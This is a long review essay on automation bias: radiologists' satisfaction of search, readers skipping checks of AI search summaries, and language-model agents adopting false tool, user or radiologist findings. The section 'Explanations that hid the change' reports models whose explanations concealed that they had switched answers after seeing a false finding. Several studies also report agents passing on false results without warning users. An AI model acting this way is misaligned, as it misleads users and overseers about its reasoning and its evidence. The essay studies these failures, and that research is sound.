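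Even a short check of an AI-drafted reply to a patient can take up all the time the draft saves. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a New York University study in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, so a physician who spends an extra 20 seconds rereading the patient's message saves no time. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* describes an analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, which found that drafts could add editing work.

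Invented citations are the strongest evidence that the cost of checking doesn't fully explain why people accept flawed drafts. Hicks's organisation, Free Law Project, offers a free tool that shows whether a cited case exists. Suppose a lookup takes $5 of a lawyer's time and filing an invented case costs the lawyer $5,000. The lookup is then worthwhile if the chance that the case is invented is above one in 1,000. Lawyers who skip it either believe the chance is lower or haven't considered that a model might invent a case.

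Either belief would be mistaken. Even specialised legal research tools, which retrieve real documents before answering, produce hallucinations at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article that UNC Law Library cites. In the message study, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. This doesn't show that fluent wording caused their confidence, because most of the drafts they had just read were correct.

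People may accept flawed AI-drafted text because it is polished or because checking it takes effort. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people the same wrong advice as either polished prose or rough notes, with or without a link to the evidence that contradicts it. If polish matters, people should accept the wrong advice more often when it is in polished prose, even when they can check it with one click.

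Studying missing content would require a different experiment, because a link can only lead to evidence for something the draft says. To notice that a drafted reply lacks a warning about a blood clot, a physician has to read the patient's message and decide what the reply should say, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save.

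## Incomplete AI answers and the search that stops too early

An AI answer can be right in everything it states and still leave out something the reader needs. To find the missing item, the reader has to keep looking after reading the answer. Radiologists have studied a similar problem, called satisfaction of search, since the 1960s. A radiologist who finds one abnormality on an X-ray becomes more likely to miss a second one on the same image.

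The term “satisfaction of search” reflects the earliest explanation for these misses. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in their review *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, trace it to the radiologists Tuddenham and Smith, who suggested in the 1960s that a first finding satisfies the reader, who then stops searching too soon. Tuddenham proposed training radiologists to scan each film systematically, for example from left to right. According to the review, these misses can account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error.

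### The same X-ray with and without an extra nodule

About 30 years passed before anyone tested the idea in a laboratory. In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) took X-rays with real ("native") abnormalities and made a second version of each by adding a simulated nodule, a small round spot, elsewhere on the image. They scored only the responses to the native abnormalities, which were identical in both versions, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the nodule. Accuracy fell significantly, and radiologists adopted the design as their standard.

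Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, applied the same logic to a task that needs no medical training. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. Each photograph had one version with an easy-to-find face, one with a faint face and one with both. Sixty untrained people and 18 radiologists searched for the faces and were allowed an average of 30 seconds per photograph.

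| | Untrained people | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faint face when it was alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Found it when there was also an easy face | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Time before giving up, nothing found | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
| Time before giving up, only the easy face found | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

The easy face therefore lowered the untrained group's performance by about 10 percentage points and the radiologists' by about 18, though the second figure is imprecise because there were so few radiologists.

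Some studies have exaggerated the effect through the way they calculate it. Researchers often count only the images on which people found the easy target first. As Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) point out in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, this discards the images on which the faint target was easy enough to find first, so the remaining ones are harder than average. They calculate how often people should find the faint target in the remaining images if the easy one does no harm:

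$$P_{\text{expected}}=\frac{P_F\,s}{P_F\,s+(1-P_F)}$$

Here $P_F$ is the detection rate for the faint target alone, and $s$ is the share of double detections in which people found the easy target first. For Hollingworth's untrained participants, $P_F$ is 0.583 and $s$ is about 0.88, which gives an expected detection rate of roughly 55%. They found 46% of the faint faces on these images. The gap is 12 points without the correction and 9 with it, so about a quarter of the apparent effect came from the uncorrected calculation.

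The effect has also changed over time. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) had 20 radiologists read 64 digital chest images with and without an added nodule. The nodule did not significantly change how well they distinguished images with other abnormalities from images without them (p = 0.93), but it made them more reluctant to report those abnormalities (p < 0.001). CAD seems to have similarly made some mammogram readers more reluctant to recall patients. When Berbaum's group reanalysed the early studies, they found the same reluctance and also a loss of accuracy. They don't know why that loss disappeared.

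This is only a partial failure to replicate, because a radiologist who is reluctant to report abnormalities still leaves out real ones. But the remedy would be different, since someone who sees the second abnormality and hesitates to report it doesn't need to search longer.

### Why a first finding hides a second

In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1991), ten readers typically spent 46 seconds on each image, whether it had two lesions, one or none. If radiologists stopped too soon after a first finding, they should have spent less time on the images with two. *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum and colleagues, 1998) tracked readers' eyes and found that they looked at the native abnormalities they missed for about as long with an added nodule (7.8 seconds) as without one (7.5 seconds). They had looked in the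 right place but failed to recognise or report what was there.

Two other explanations fit these results better. Finding one abnormality may prime people to look for similar ones, or it may take up attention and memory needed for the rest of the search. Adamo and colleagues cite evidence for both. In a simulated baggage check, people missed fewer second items when the two items were alike. In a search for letters on a screen, they missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared after they found it. Priming can't be the only cause, because people also miss second targets that are identical to the first.

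Equal viewing times don't rule out early stopping, however, because readers spend part of that time studying and reporting the first finding. Hollingworth and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Berbaum's group that used chest CT scans, which consist of many slices. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule and 12 seconds less on all the others, and total time did not differ significantly.

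After subtracting the time that untrained participants spent reporting faces, Hollingworth and colleagues still found that the participants gave up almost four seconds earlier when they had found an easy face. Participants who searched longer after finding an easy face also found more of the faint ones (a correlation of 0.54).

Stopping earlier in this task may have been reasonable. Each untrained participant saw 36 photographs with an easy face, of which 12 (one in three) also had a faint one, and 24 without an easy face, of which 12 (one in two) had a faint one. Nobody told the participants these proportions, but anyone who picked them up would have had good reason to search less after finding an easy face. The participants still missed faces that they would otherwise have found. Stopping early can therefore be a reasonable use of time even when it causes misses, and the same is true when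 someone reads an AI answer.

### When software makes the first finding

In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) tested what happens when software points out the first abnormality. They had 16 readers examine 57 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. The simulated CAD marks always pointed to the nodule and nothing else.

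The marks helped readers find nodules, but the area under the curve for other abnormalities was still lower when a nodule was present (0.65 compared with 0.68). The loss was about as large as in an earlier experiment without marks (p = 0.52 for the difference). Readers were also somewhat more reluctant to report other abnormalities than in the earlier studies (p = 0.052). Berbaum and colleagues think this may mean that readers searched less for them.

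Correctly marking one abnormality therefore did not stop readers from missing others, but it did not clearly make them miss more. The comparison with unmarked images is between separate experiments, so small differences could be due to differences between the readers. A lung-nodule detector isn't designed to report broken ribs, so the absence of a mark on a rib is not evidence that the rib is intact.

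*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) gives an invented example with current AI. A radiologist confirms a suspicious lesion that both an earlier ultrasound report and the AI pointed out, stops searching, and misses a cluster of calcium specks in the other breast.

Omissions are harder to notice in an AI's text answer than in its marks on an image. A radiologist still has the whole X-ray in front of her and may by chance notice a second abnormality that the AI didn't mark. Someone reading an AI summary of a medical record won't see an omitted allergy unless she opens the record.

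### Counting what an answer leaves out

A reviewer can count the wrong statements in a summary by checking each sentence against the source. To count omissions, she first has to list what the summary should have contained. She should write this list before reading the summary, because a fluent summary may shape her idea of what matters.

The omission rate depends on how it is calculated. Suppose that 100 medical records each contain 20 facts that a doctor needs, and that the AI summaries leave out 60 of these 2,000 facts. The omission rate is 3% per fact. If no summary leaves out more than one fact, 60% of the summaries are incomplete, and if only six of the missing facts could change a treatment, 6% of the summaries contain a dangerous omission. A hospital would want the last figure.

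Auditors can also check answers against a list of safeguards. Google shows an AI-generated summary, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Hu and colleagues, which found that AI Overviews appeared on 84% of result pages for questions about baby care and pregnancy and often lacked medical safeguards or warnings. A parent can easily overlook a missing warning, because the answer to her question may be correct.

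*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) compared 2.8 million search results and found significantly less variety in AI results than in traditional ones, in every category of information. A reader who sees only one version is less likely to notice that another source mentions something extra. Less variety doesn't prove that something important is missing, though, because ten web pages that repeat each other are no more complete than one.

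### What people do after an AI summary

The best-known evidence on checking comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, and Chapekis and colleagues at Pew later analysed the data in more detail. The participants made 68,879 distinct Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI summary.

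| Next action | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went to another site | about 65% | about 69% |

The last row, calculated by subtracting the others, shows that most people continued in some way whether or not they saw a summary.

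Searches that produce a summary tend to be longer than those that don't and are more often questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. Chapekis and colleagues controlled for these features and for differences between people, and both gaps remained significant. They don't claim that the summaries caused the gaps.

The reported coefficients also show a weaker link between summaries and ending a session for questions. Among searches containing a noun and a verb, the odds of ending the session were about 1.8 times as high with a summary as without one if the search was not phrased as a question, but only 1.3 times as high if it was. Questions are the searches that a summary is most likely to answer, so if people simply stopped whenever they had an answer, one would expect the link to be stronger for questions.

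The measure of stopping is also crude. The study treated a session as over when someone left the browser for five seconds or more, so a person who switched to another app to check the answer would count as having stopped. The researchers collected the result pages in April, after the searches, so some of the summaries may have differed from what people saw.

People follow links even less often from chatbots. According to Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Sessions and queries are not directly comparable. One ChatGPT session can contain several questions, which makes the gap look smaller than it is, but people also use ChatGPT for tasks such as writing that need no outside source, which makes it look larger.

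Citations may discourage checking. *The Rise of AI Search* describes a large experiment in which links and references raised people's trust in AI search results even when the references were wrong or invented. If only 1% of visits lead to a click on a cited source, few readers will find out that a source is bad, or that it contains a warning the summary left out.

### Choosing a car with a language model

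Click records can't show whether people ended up with the right answer. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested whether people chose correctly in an experiment with 90 participants. Each participant chose the better of two cars for a delivery business, five times. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, with the rear seats folded down. The researchers randomly gave participants either an ordinary web search or a tool built on GPT-3.5, a language model now long out of date.

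For the last pair, the researchers chose a car for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the seats up. The figure was a real measurement but omitted the relevant condition.

| | Web search | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct, four ordinary choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct, last choice | 93% | 47% |

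The excess error rate on the last choice was 46 percentage points. Of the 51 people who used the language model, 30 made only one query on that choice, and 23 of those 30 got the wrong answer and accepted it. The 11 who made four or more queries all chose correctly. No one who saw the suspiciously small figure asked about it again. Afterwards, the two groups rated their tools equally reliable.

Participants received a fixed payment however well they chose, so they had little reason to double-check. The language model had also worked well for its users on the previous four choices. They could check its answer only by asking it again in the experiment's search box, whereas the other group could compare web pages.

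In a second experiment, 120 people used a language model, and some saw red highlighting on figures the model had assigned a low probability. When the model's first answer tended to be wrong, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% to 58% of those with it. Highlighting worked by making people ask again. Among those who had first asked for the whole comparison at once, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up, compared with 2 of 19 without it. Those 19 people had also asked only 2 follow-ups on the previous choice, where the answer was right, so without a cue they checked wrong answers no more often than right ones.

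This remedy is of little use against omissions, because software can't colour a sentence that isn't there. At best, it could warn that a summary seems short for its source, or list the parts of a record that it didn't use.

### A model of missed items

An item goes missing when the answer omits it and the user fails to recover it. With $c$ as the completeness of the answer (the share of needed items it includes) and $k$ as the chance that the user checks and finds an omitted item,

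$$P(\text{miss})=(1-c)\times(1-k)$$

The table gives the share of needed items that the user misses.

| Completeness of the answer | User recovers half of what is omitted | User recovers a fifth | User never checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| 90% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 4% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1% |

A user who finds half of the items missing from a 90% complete summary misses 5% of all the items. If a better summary is 95% complete and she stops checking because it is so good, she still misses 5%, so the improvement only saves her time.

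Suppose a doctor who reads a whole record without AI overlooks 8% of the facts in it. With a 95% complete AI summary, she would miss fewer facts even if she never checked it against the record. With a 90% complete summary, she would miss fewer only if she recovered more than a fifth of the omitted facts, and with an 80% complete summary, she would have to recover more than three-fifths.

The car experiment gives rough values for $k$. If every follow-up question had recovered the missing item, $k$ would have been 2/19 (11%) without highlighting and 15/31 (48%) with it. With a 90% complete answer, users would have missed 8.9% of the items without highlighting and 5.2% with it. These estimates are optimistic because some follow-ups would fail.

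The click data suggest a smaller effect than the headlines about halved clicks do. If clicking a link were the only way to recover an omitted item and always worked, $k$ would be 9% at the rate Pew recorded on pages with a summary, and 15% if people had kept clicking at the 15% rate. The share of omitted items that people miss would rise from 85% to 91%, a relative increase of 7%, because most people click nothing at either rate. The loss was far larger in the car experiment, where people would otherwise have had to compare sources to finish the task.

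The model assumes users take in everything in the answer, although people also overlook items in long summaries. It also uses one value of $k$ for every item. The facts a summary omits, like the cancers that software misses, may be harder to find than average, which would lower $k$.

### Whether a shorter search is a sensible saving

People who search less after a good answer may be saving time. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft reviewed recordings of complete search sessions and judged that 53.2% of the 1,895 searches without a click had succeeded. A missing click is therefore poor evidence that someone gave up too soon. The other 46.8% had failed, compared with 6.5% of the searches with a click. The researchers deliberately included many difficult sessions, so these are not the rates for ordinary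 searches.

This measure is weak at detecting omissions. The judges inferred success from behaviour, such as whether people rephrased their search, so they could not tell whether a satisfied person had received a complete answer.

Going by the car experiment, the language model saves users about 180 minutes over 100 choices. If its answers are misleading on 10 of them, users make about 4.6 more wrong choices than they would with web search, which is one extra mistake for every 39 minutes saved. That trade-off is good when choosing a film and bad when buying a delivery van or checking a patient's allergies. Stopping after one answer can therefore be sensible or careless depending on the stakes, which click records don't include.

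To separate the two readings, researchers need to know what an answer left out and whether the user still got that information. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes an experiment with 37,561 readers of The Washington Post's website in late 2024. The Post randomly showed some readers an AI answer above the usual search results and others only the results. Random assignment avoids the doubt about cause in Pew's data, but it doesn't show which readers missed something they needed.

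A more informative experiment would give some people a complete answer, some the same answer with one important item removed, and some only ordinary search results. It would vary how serious a mistake would be for them, and test afterwards whether they knew the item. If people are saving time sensibly, they should check more when mistakes are more serious, and the time they save should be worth more than the items they miss. If they stop because the answer looks finished, they should check just as rarely when the stakes are high, and miss items that people with ordinary search results find.

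## Language models that rely on faulty tools

Language models often work as agents, calling tools such as a web search, a calculator or an image analyser and building their answers from the results. The model is then the decision maker and the tool is the aid, and the model can make errors of both omission and commission.

Errors of omission and commission are easier to measure in models than in people. Researchers can record a model's own answer, then restart it from that point with a true tool result, a false one, or none. A radiologist who reads the same images twice may remember them or change her standards in between.

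### Medical imaging agents that gave up correct answers

In a pilot audit in August 2026, Roy and colleagues gave four of Anthropic's Claude models 20 yes/no questions about medical images drawn at random from a public dataset. Each model first answered from the image alone. The researchers then presented a finding that was the opposite of the truth, and the model answered again. In one condition the finding came from an image-analysis tool that the model could call, and in the other it was a quoted sentence attributed to a radiologist. The researchers did not tell the models that a finding might be false.

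The last two columns of the table cover only the questions that a model had first answered correctly.

| Model, from weakest to strongest tier | Correct from the image alone | Gave up the correct answer after the tool's finding | Gave it up after the radiologist's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0% (18 answers) | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.4% (14 answers) | 42.9% | 85.7% |
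| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.0% (15 answers) | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.2% (13 answers) | 7.7% | 76.9% |

Better image reading doesn't explain why the stronger models resisted the tool, since their unaided accuracy was lower. Opus 5 gave the same answer to 16 of 18 questions whether the tool's finding was true or false, so its low rate doesn't mean that it could tell true findings from false ones. It was right on 13 questions unaided and 12 with false findings, so it was right on at most 14 with true ones. A tool that was always right would hardly have helped it, which looks more like disuse than good judgement.

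It was sometimes reasonable for Opus 5 to give up a correct answer, because deferring to a radiologist is sensible when the answer is a guess. A guess on a yes/no question is right half the time, so if the model knew the answers to 8 questions and guessed on the other 10, it would have been right on 13, five of them by luck. But it gave up 10 of its 13 correct answers, twice as many as luck would account for.

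The gap between the two conditions doesn't prove that models defer to human authority, because the conditions also differed in how the finding reached the model. The radiologist's sentence appeared in the conversation automatically, as text, while the tool's finding arrived as structured data and only if the model called the tool. Sonnet 5 called it in 8 of its 15 cases, and the main analysis counts the other seven as resistance. Sonnet 5 gave up its answer in three of the eight cases (37.5%) where it saw the false finding. Roy and colleagues would need two more conditions to separate the effect of the source from that of the format: a radiologist's finding that the model retrieves with a tool, and a machine's finding that appears as text.

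The researchers planned to run 251 questions but ran only 20, so each rate is uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points in either direction. All the models came from one company, and they used different settings for reasoning before answering. The direction of the gap is more credible than any of the percentages.

### Explanations that hid the change

The models' explanations gave almost no sign that the models had changed their answers. Roy and colleagues sorted the errors into eleven groups by model and condition. In ten groups, no explanation mentioned disagreement with the false finding, and in the eleventh, 2 of 13 did. In every group, at least two-thirds of the explanations cited the image as the basis for the wrong answer. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that both sides of the diaphragm had their normal domed shape. After reading the radiologist's sentence, it wrote that the dome was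 gone.

Airline pilots similarly remembered signs of an engine fire that the simulator had never shown. Anyone who reads only the final explanation would take it for an independent reading of the image. Sonnet 5, one of the four tested models, assigned the labels, and no human checked them. The answer form did not ask about disagreements, and asking might have revealed more of them.

### The same false result from a tool or a user

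Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, ran a larger test with 14 models and three tools: a web search, a code executor for arithmetic, and a second language model that summarised documents. They altered the tools' results and measured the override rate, or how often a model adopted the false result on items it had answered correctly without the tool. The override rate averaged 56.4% for search, 33.5% for arithmetic and 26.8% for summaries when the false results were plausible.

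For six of the models, they also supplied the same false content as a message from the user or as a background document.

| Task | Override rate, result from a tool | From the user | From a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 66.7% | 71.1% | 78.9% |
| Document summaries | 26.0% | 25.6% | 27.1% |
| Arithmetic | 39.4% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

In arithmetic, models followed the tool and almost never the user, the reverse of what happened with the medical images. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) also found that models gave less weight to their own prior answer when a number came from a tool than when the same number came from a user. Models seem to have no general preference for either source. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) found that eight models, most of them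 now old, rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. When the same models saw the track records of both and had to bet on one, they chose the algorithm more often, even when the algorithm had done worse.

Following a calculator against one's own answer can be the right choice. Suppose that a model solves 93% of problems correctly by itself and that calculators are right 99.9% of the time. When the two disagree, the odds that the calculator is right are

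$$\frac{0.999\times 0.07}{0.001\times 0.93}\approx 75$$

This defence fails when the error is large enough to notice. Yang and colleagues also tested arithmetic results that were wrong by a factor of 2 to about 100, and the models still adopted 24.5% of them.

When two Qwen models adopted a false arithmetic result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. But across the search and arithmetic tasks, only 4.2% of the final answers with a false result included a warning to the user.

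### Code auditors that check alarms but accept assurances

*Trusting the Tool*, a study from October 2026, tested whether the content of a tool's false message matters. The models audited C and C++ functions for security flaws. The functions came in pairs, one vulnerable and one with the flaw repaired. The researchers built an analyser that lists each risky operation, the checks that protect it and the checks that are missing.

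Each model saw a function under up to six conditions:

- no notes from the analyser;
- all of its notes, which were true;
- only the true notes about the operations that the repair affected;
- only true notes about other operations;
- a false assurance that a missing check existed (vulnerable functions only);
- a false alarm that an existing check was missing (repaired functions only).

A careful reader of the function could refute either kind of false note. The study covered 916 pairs, eleven model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

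Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 points, which could be chance. DeepSeek's chat model detected 75% of 83 vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, but 64% when given false assurances. Of 67 repaired functions, it correctly passed 67% with true notes and 79% with false alarms, apparently because the alarms led it to look for the check, which it found.

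The 11-point loss is larger than the excess error rate because it is measured against true notes instead of no notes. The relevant true notes had raised detection by about 6 points, so detection with false assurances was only about 5 points lower than with no aid.

Accuracy is also a poor measure for models that flag nearly every function, since an alarm can't push them much further. The researchers therefore measured how far each false note moved the verdict towards its own claim:

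$$A=\big[P(\text{safe}\mid\text{false assurance})-P(\text{safe}\mid\text{true notes})\big]-\big[P(\text{vulnerable}\mid\text{false alarm})-P(\text{vulnerable}\mid\text{true notes})\big]$$

The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers repaired ones. $A$ is zero if a model follows both kinds of false note equally. The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, then tested it on seven new models. $A$ averaged 0.16 across the seven (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive in six. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of the seven, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

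The models may have accepted false assurances because they didn't check them or because they couldn't refute them. During audits, DeepSeek's chat model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it in a separate request to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually refute an assurance but seldom tried to during audits. False assurances were still somewhat harder for it to refute. Among 57 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, it refuted every false claim about 48 of the repaired functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones. A model can refute a false alarm by finding the line that contains the check, but to refute a false assurance it must read the whole function to establish that there is no check.

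Under Skitka's definition, a model that accepts a note falsely assuring it that code is sound makes a commission error, because the note is explicit and the code contradicts it. But the model misses a flaw, and the cause is much like that of an omission error, because the note gives the model a reason to stop looking. Radiologists who saw a "normal" tag in German screening were in a similar position.

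### Instructions and separate checks

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to verify what the tool returns. In Roy's audit, this lowered the rate of commission errors from 83.3% to 50.0% for Haiku 4.5 and roughly halved it for Sonnet 4.6, but none of the reductions was significant after correction for multiple tests. In Yang's experiment, a similar instruction lowered the adoption of false results from 75.4% to 70.0% in search and from 40.2% to 30.4% in arithmetic.

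*Trusting the Tool* also shows how easily researchers can overestimate how well such instructions work. Rewording each assurance as a claim to verify raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%, but the researchers had picked this wording as the best of four on the same functions. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance.

Moving the checking out of the audit worked better. In a separate request, the model compared each note with the code, and the audit then listed the refuted notes as contradicted. On 300 new pairs, with the analysis fixed in advance, DeepSeek's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, and its rate under true notes did not fall. A Qwen model's rate under false assurances rose from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

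DeepSeek scored 66%, higher than the roughly 60% it achieved on the same functions with true notes, so the remedy did more than undo the harm. Showing that an assurance is false probably helps because it reveals where a check is missing. This would be less useful with a real analyser whose mistakes were mostly about harmless code.

Asking the model for a verdict before it saw the notes improved its results against false assurances by only about 5 points. The medical imaging models also answered first, yet they changed most of their correct answers after seeing the radiologist's sentence. Answering first therefore seems to be a weak safeguard for models.

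### Results with something missing

The closest match to a human omission error occurs when a tool returns partial information and the model treats it as complete. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines a silent failure as a tool call that appears to succeed but returns insufficient information without adequately disclosing the limitation.

Silent failures are common in real services. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent plausible but mistaken requests to 15 public research databases, and 11 of the databases failed silently at least once. Some ignored a misnamed filter, which inflated one count by a factor of 691. Others returned fewer records than requested, with no error message.

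An agent can catch an ignored filter with extra queries. Suppose a catalogue holds 120 human samples, 30 of them from the liver, and its search ignores the word "liver". A query for human liver samples returns 120, and so does a query for human samples that are not from the liver. The two counts can't both be right, because they add up to 240 and the catalogue holds only 120 human samples.

In tests with injected faults, seven models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. Warning them that the result had failed this kind of check only reduced this to 70.1%. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the rate fell to 18.2%, though it ranged from 0% to 59% between models. It fell to 1.7% when the software that ran the tools withheld the suspect number. However, agents guarded in this way often give no answer. With faults in a quarter of tasks, they answered 67% of the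 tasks.

Models respond better to an explicit error message than to a plausible wrong result. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into 24 multi-step tasks and ran six models on them. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as an altered number or a list with an item missing. They reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. A prompt instruction to check every result made no difference, just as the "Verify" reminder made none for Skitka's student crews. Versions of the models that reason at length before answering noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions.

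*RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, found that a checker made agents notice wrong values and fetch them again more often, but improved their final success only slightly.

### How far the human terms fit

The terms "omission error" and "commission error" describe behaviour, so researchers can apply them to a model without assuming anything about how it works internally. They still have to establish what other evidence the model had available. A model that reports a wrong count from a silently failing database has made a commission error only if it could have run the extra queries or had received a warning. In the medical audit, the model had the image throughout, so "commission error" is the right term.

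Like people, models make commission errors in different ways. The code auditors mostly failed to check, as Skitka thought her students had. Other models checked and then disregarded the result, which is called discounting. Kawada and Kellis asked models to judge a proposed answer in one trial and to use it in another. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time.

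"Complacency" fits less well, because people become complacent after using a reliable aid while other tasks compete for their attention. Roy's models met each case in a new session, so unlike Dratsch's radiologists they had seen no good advice beforehand, and they had no competing task. Yet Haiku 4.5 followed the tool's false finding five times out of six. The habit must come from training or from the way the prompt presents the tool, so the usual advice to let operators see the aid fail has no obvious equivalent for models unless developers include such failures in training. Yang and colleagues tried this with several training methods, and none greatly reduced the adoption of false search results. The largest reduction, 4.7 points, came with a small loss of accuracy when the results were true.

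When a person relies on such an agent, the agent's errors can combine with the person's. An agent that adopts a false result without warning the user is a decision aid that has failed silently. The user sees only a finished answer, often with an explanation that cites the evidence the agent overrode.

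## Which error is more common

Experiments have produced conflicting results on which error is more common. Skitka's students missed 41% of the events that their aid failed to report (omission errors) and followed 65% of its wrong directives (commission errors). In a later experiment, medical students had a higher rate of omission errors than commission errors. Neither result settles the question, because people also make mistakes without an aid, and they make some kinds of mistake much more often than others.

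### Failed alerts in a prescribing system

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient came with a list of medicines, exactly one of which was dangerous for that patient, for example because of its dose or an interaction with another drug.

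For three of the patients, the system raised an alert only for the dangerous medicine. For another three, it raised no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one. For the remaining three, it raised no alerts, and the students knew this. The students could consult a standard drug reference throughout. The experimenters told them to double-check the alerts against it and to trust the reference if the two disagreed.

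| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Failed alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

When the alerts failed, the students made more omission errors than commission errors (77.8% compared with 64.3%), although the difference was significant only when the experimenters interrupted them with another task. But even without alerts, the students missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines, and they seldom withheld a safe one. Compared with no alerts, failed alerts therefore raised the error rate by 28.7 percentage points for omission and 56.9 for commission. The increase for commission was about twice as large as the increase for omission in each of the three kinds of scenario (simple, simple with an interruption, and complex).

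Percentage points have a drawback of their own. Failed alerts could have raised the omission rate by at most 50.9 points, because the students already missed the other 49.1% of the dangerous medicines, while the commission rate had 92.6 points of room to rise. One way to allow for this is to ask what share of the decisions that students would have got right went wrong:

$$\text{share of correct decisions lost}=\frac{\text{excess error rate}}{1-P(\text{error}\mid\text{no aid})}$$

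This gives 28.7/50.9 = 56% for omission and 56.9/92.6 = 61% for commission, which are nearly equal. The calculation assumes that a failed alert never turns a wrong decision into a right one.

Depending on the measure, the same data therefore show that omission errors are more common, that commission errors are far more common, or that the two are about equally common. A hospital that wants to know how many mistakes the system adds should use the increase in percentage points. The share of correct decisions lost is more useful for comparing how strongly missing and false alerts mislead people.

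Some features of the design may have affected the two errors differently:

- **Both failures happened with the same patient.** A student who had just dealt with a false alert may have assumed that she had found the patient's problem and stopped looking, as in satisfaction of search. Part of the omission excess may then come from the false alert and not from the missing one.
- **Overriding took more effort than obeying.** A student could remove the medicine straight away, but had to give a reason to keep it. This probably raised the commission rate.
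- **The alerts were worse than the students expected.** The experimenters described them as highly accurate and only occasionally wrong, but they failed for half of the patients who had them. Students who trusted the description had a reason to follow the alerts, though not to skip the drug reference.

### How much commission rates vary

The life-support simulation that Manzey and colleagues used could produce only commission errors, because an alarm came on for every fault and the aid failed only by naming the wrong fault. In their first experiment, the error rate was 43% with an aid and 7% without one.

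The aid had three versions. One named the fault, another also listed the steps for dealing with it, and the most automated one carried out those steps once the student confirmed. The wrong diagnosis misled 6, 7 and 5 of the 14 students in each group, so more automation did not clearly lead to more errors, but groups of 14 could have revealed only a very large difference. In an earlier experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, an aid for pilots flying in icy conditions did more harm when its wrong advice covered what to do as well as where the ice was.

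The second experiment tested whether people who have seen the aid fail are less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. All 88 students used the most automated aid. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start, and all of them received one at the end, after 5 or 20 correct ones. The table shows how many accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
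|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

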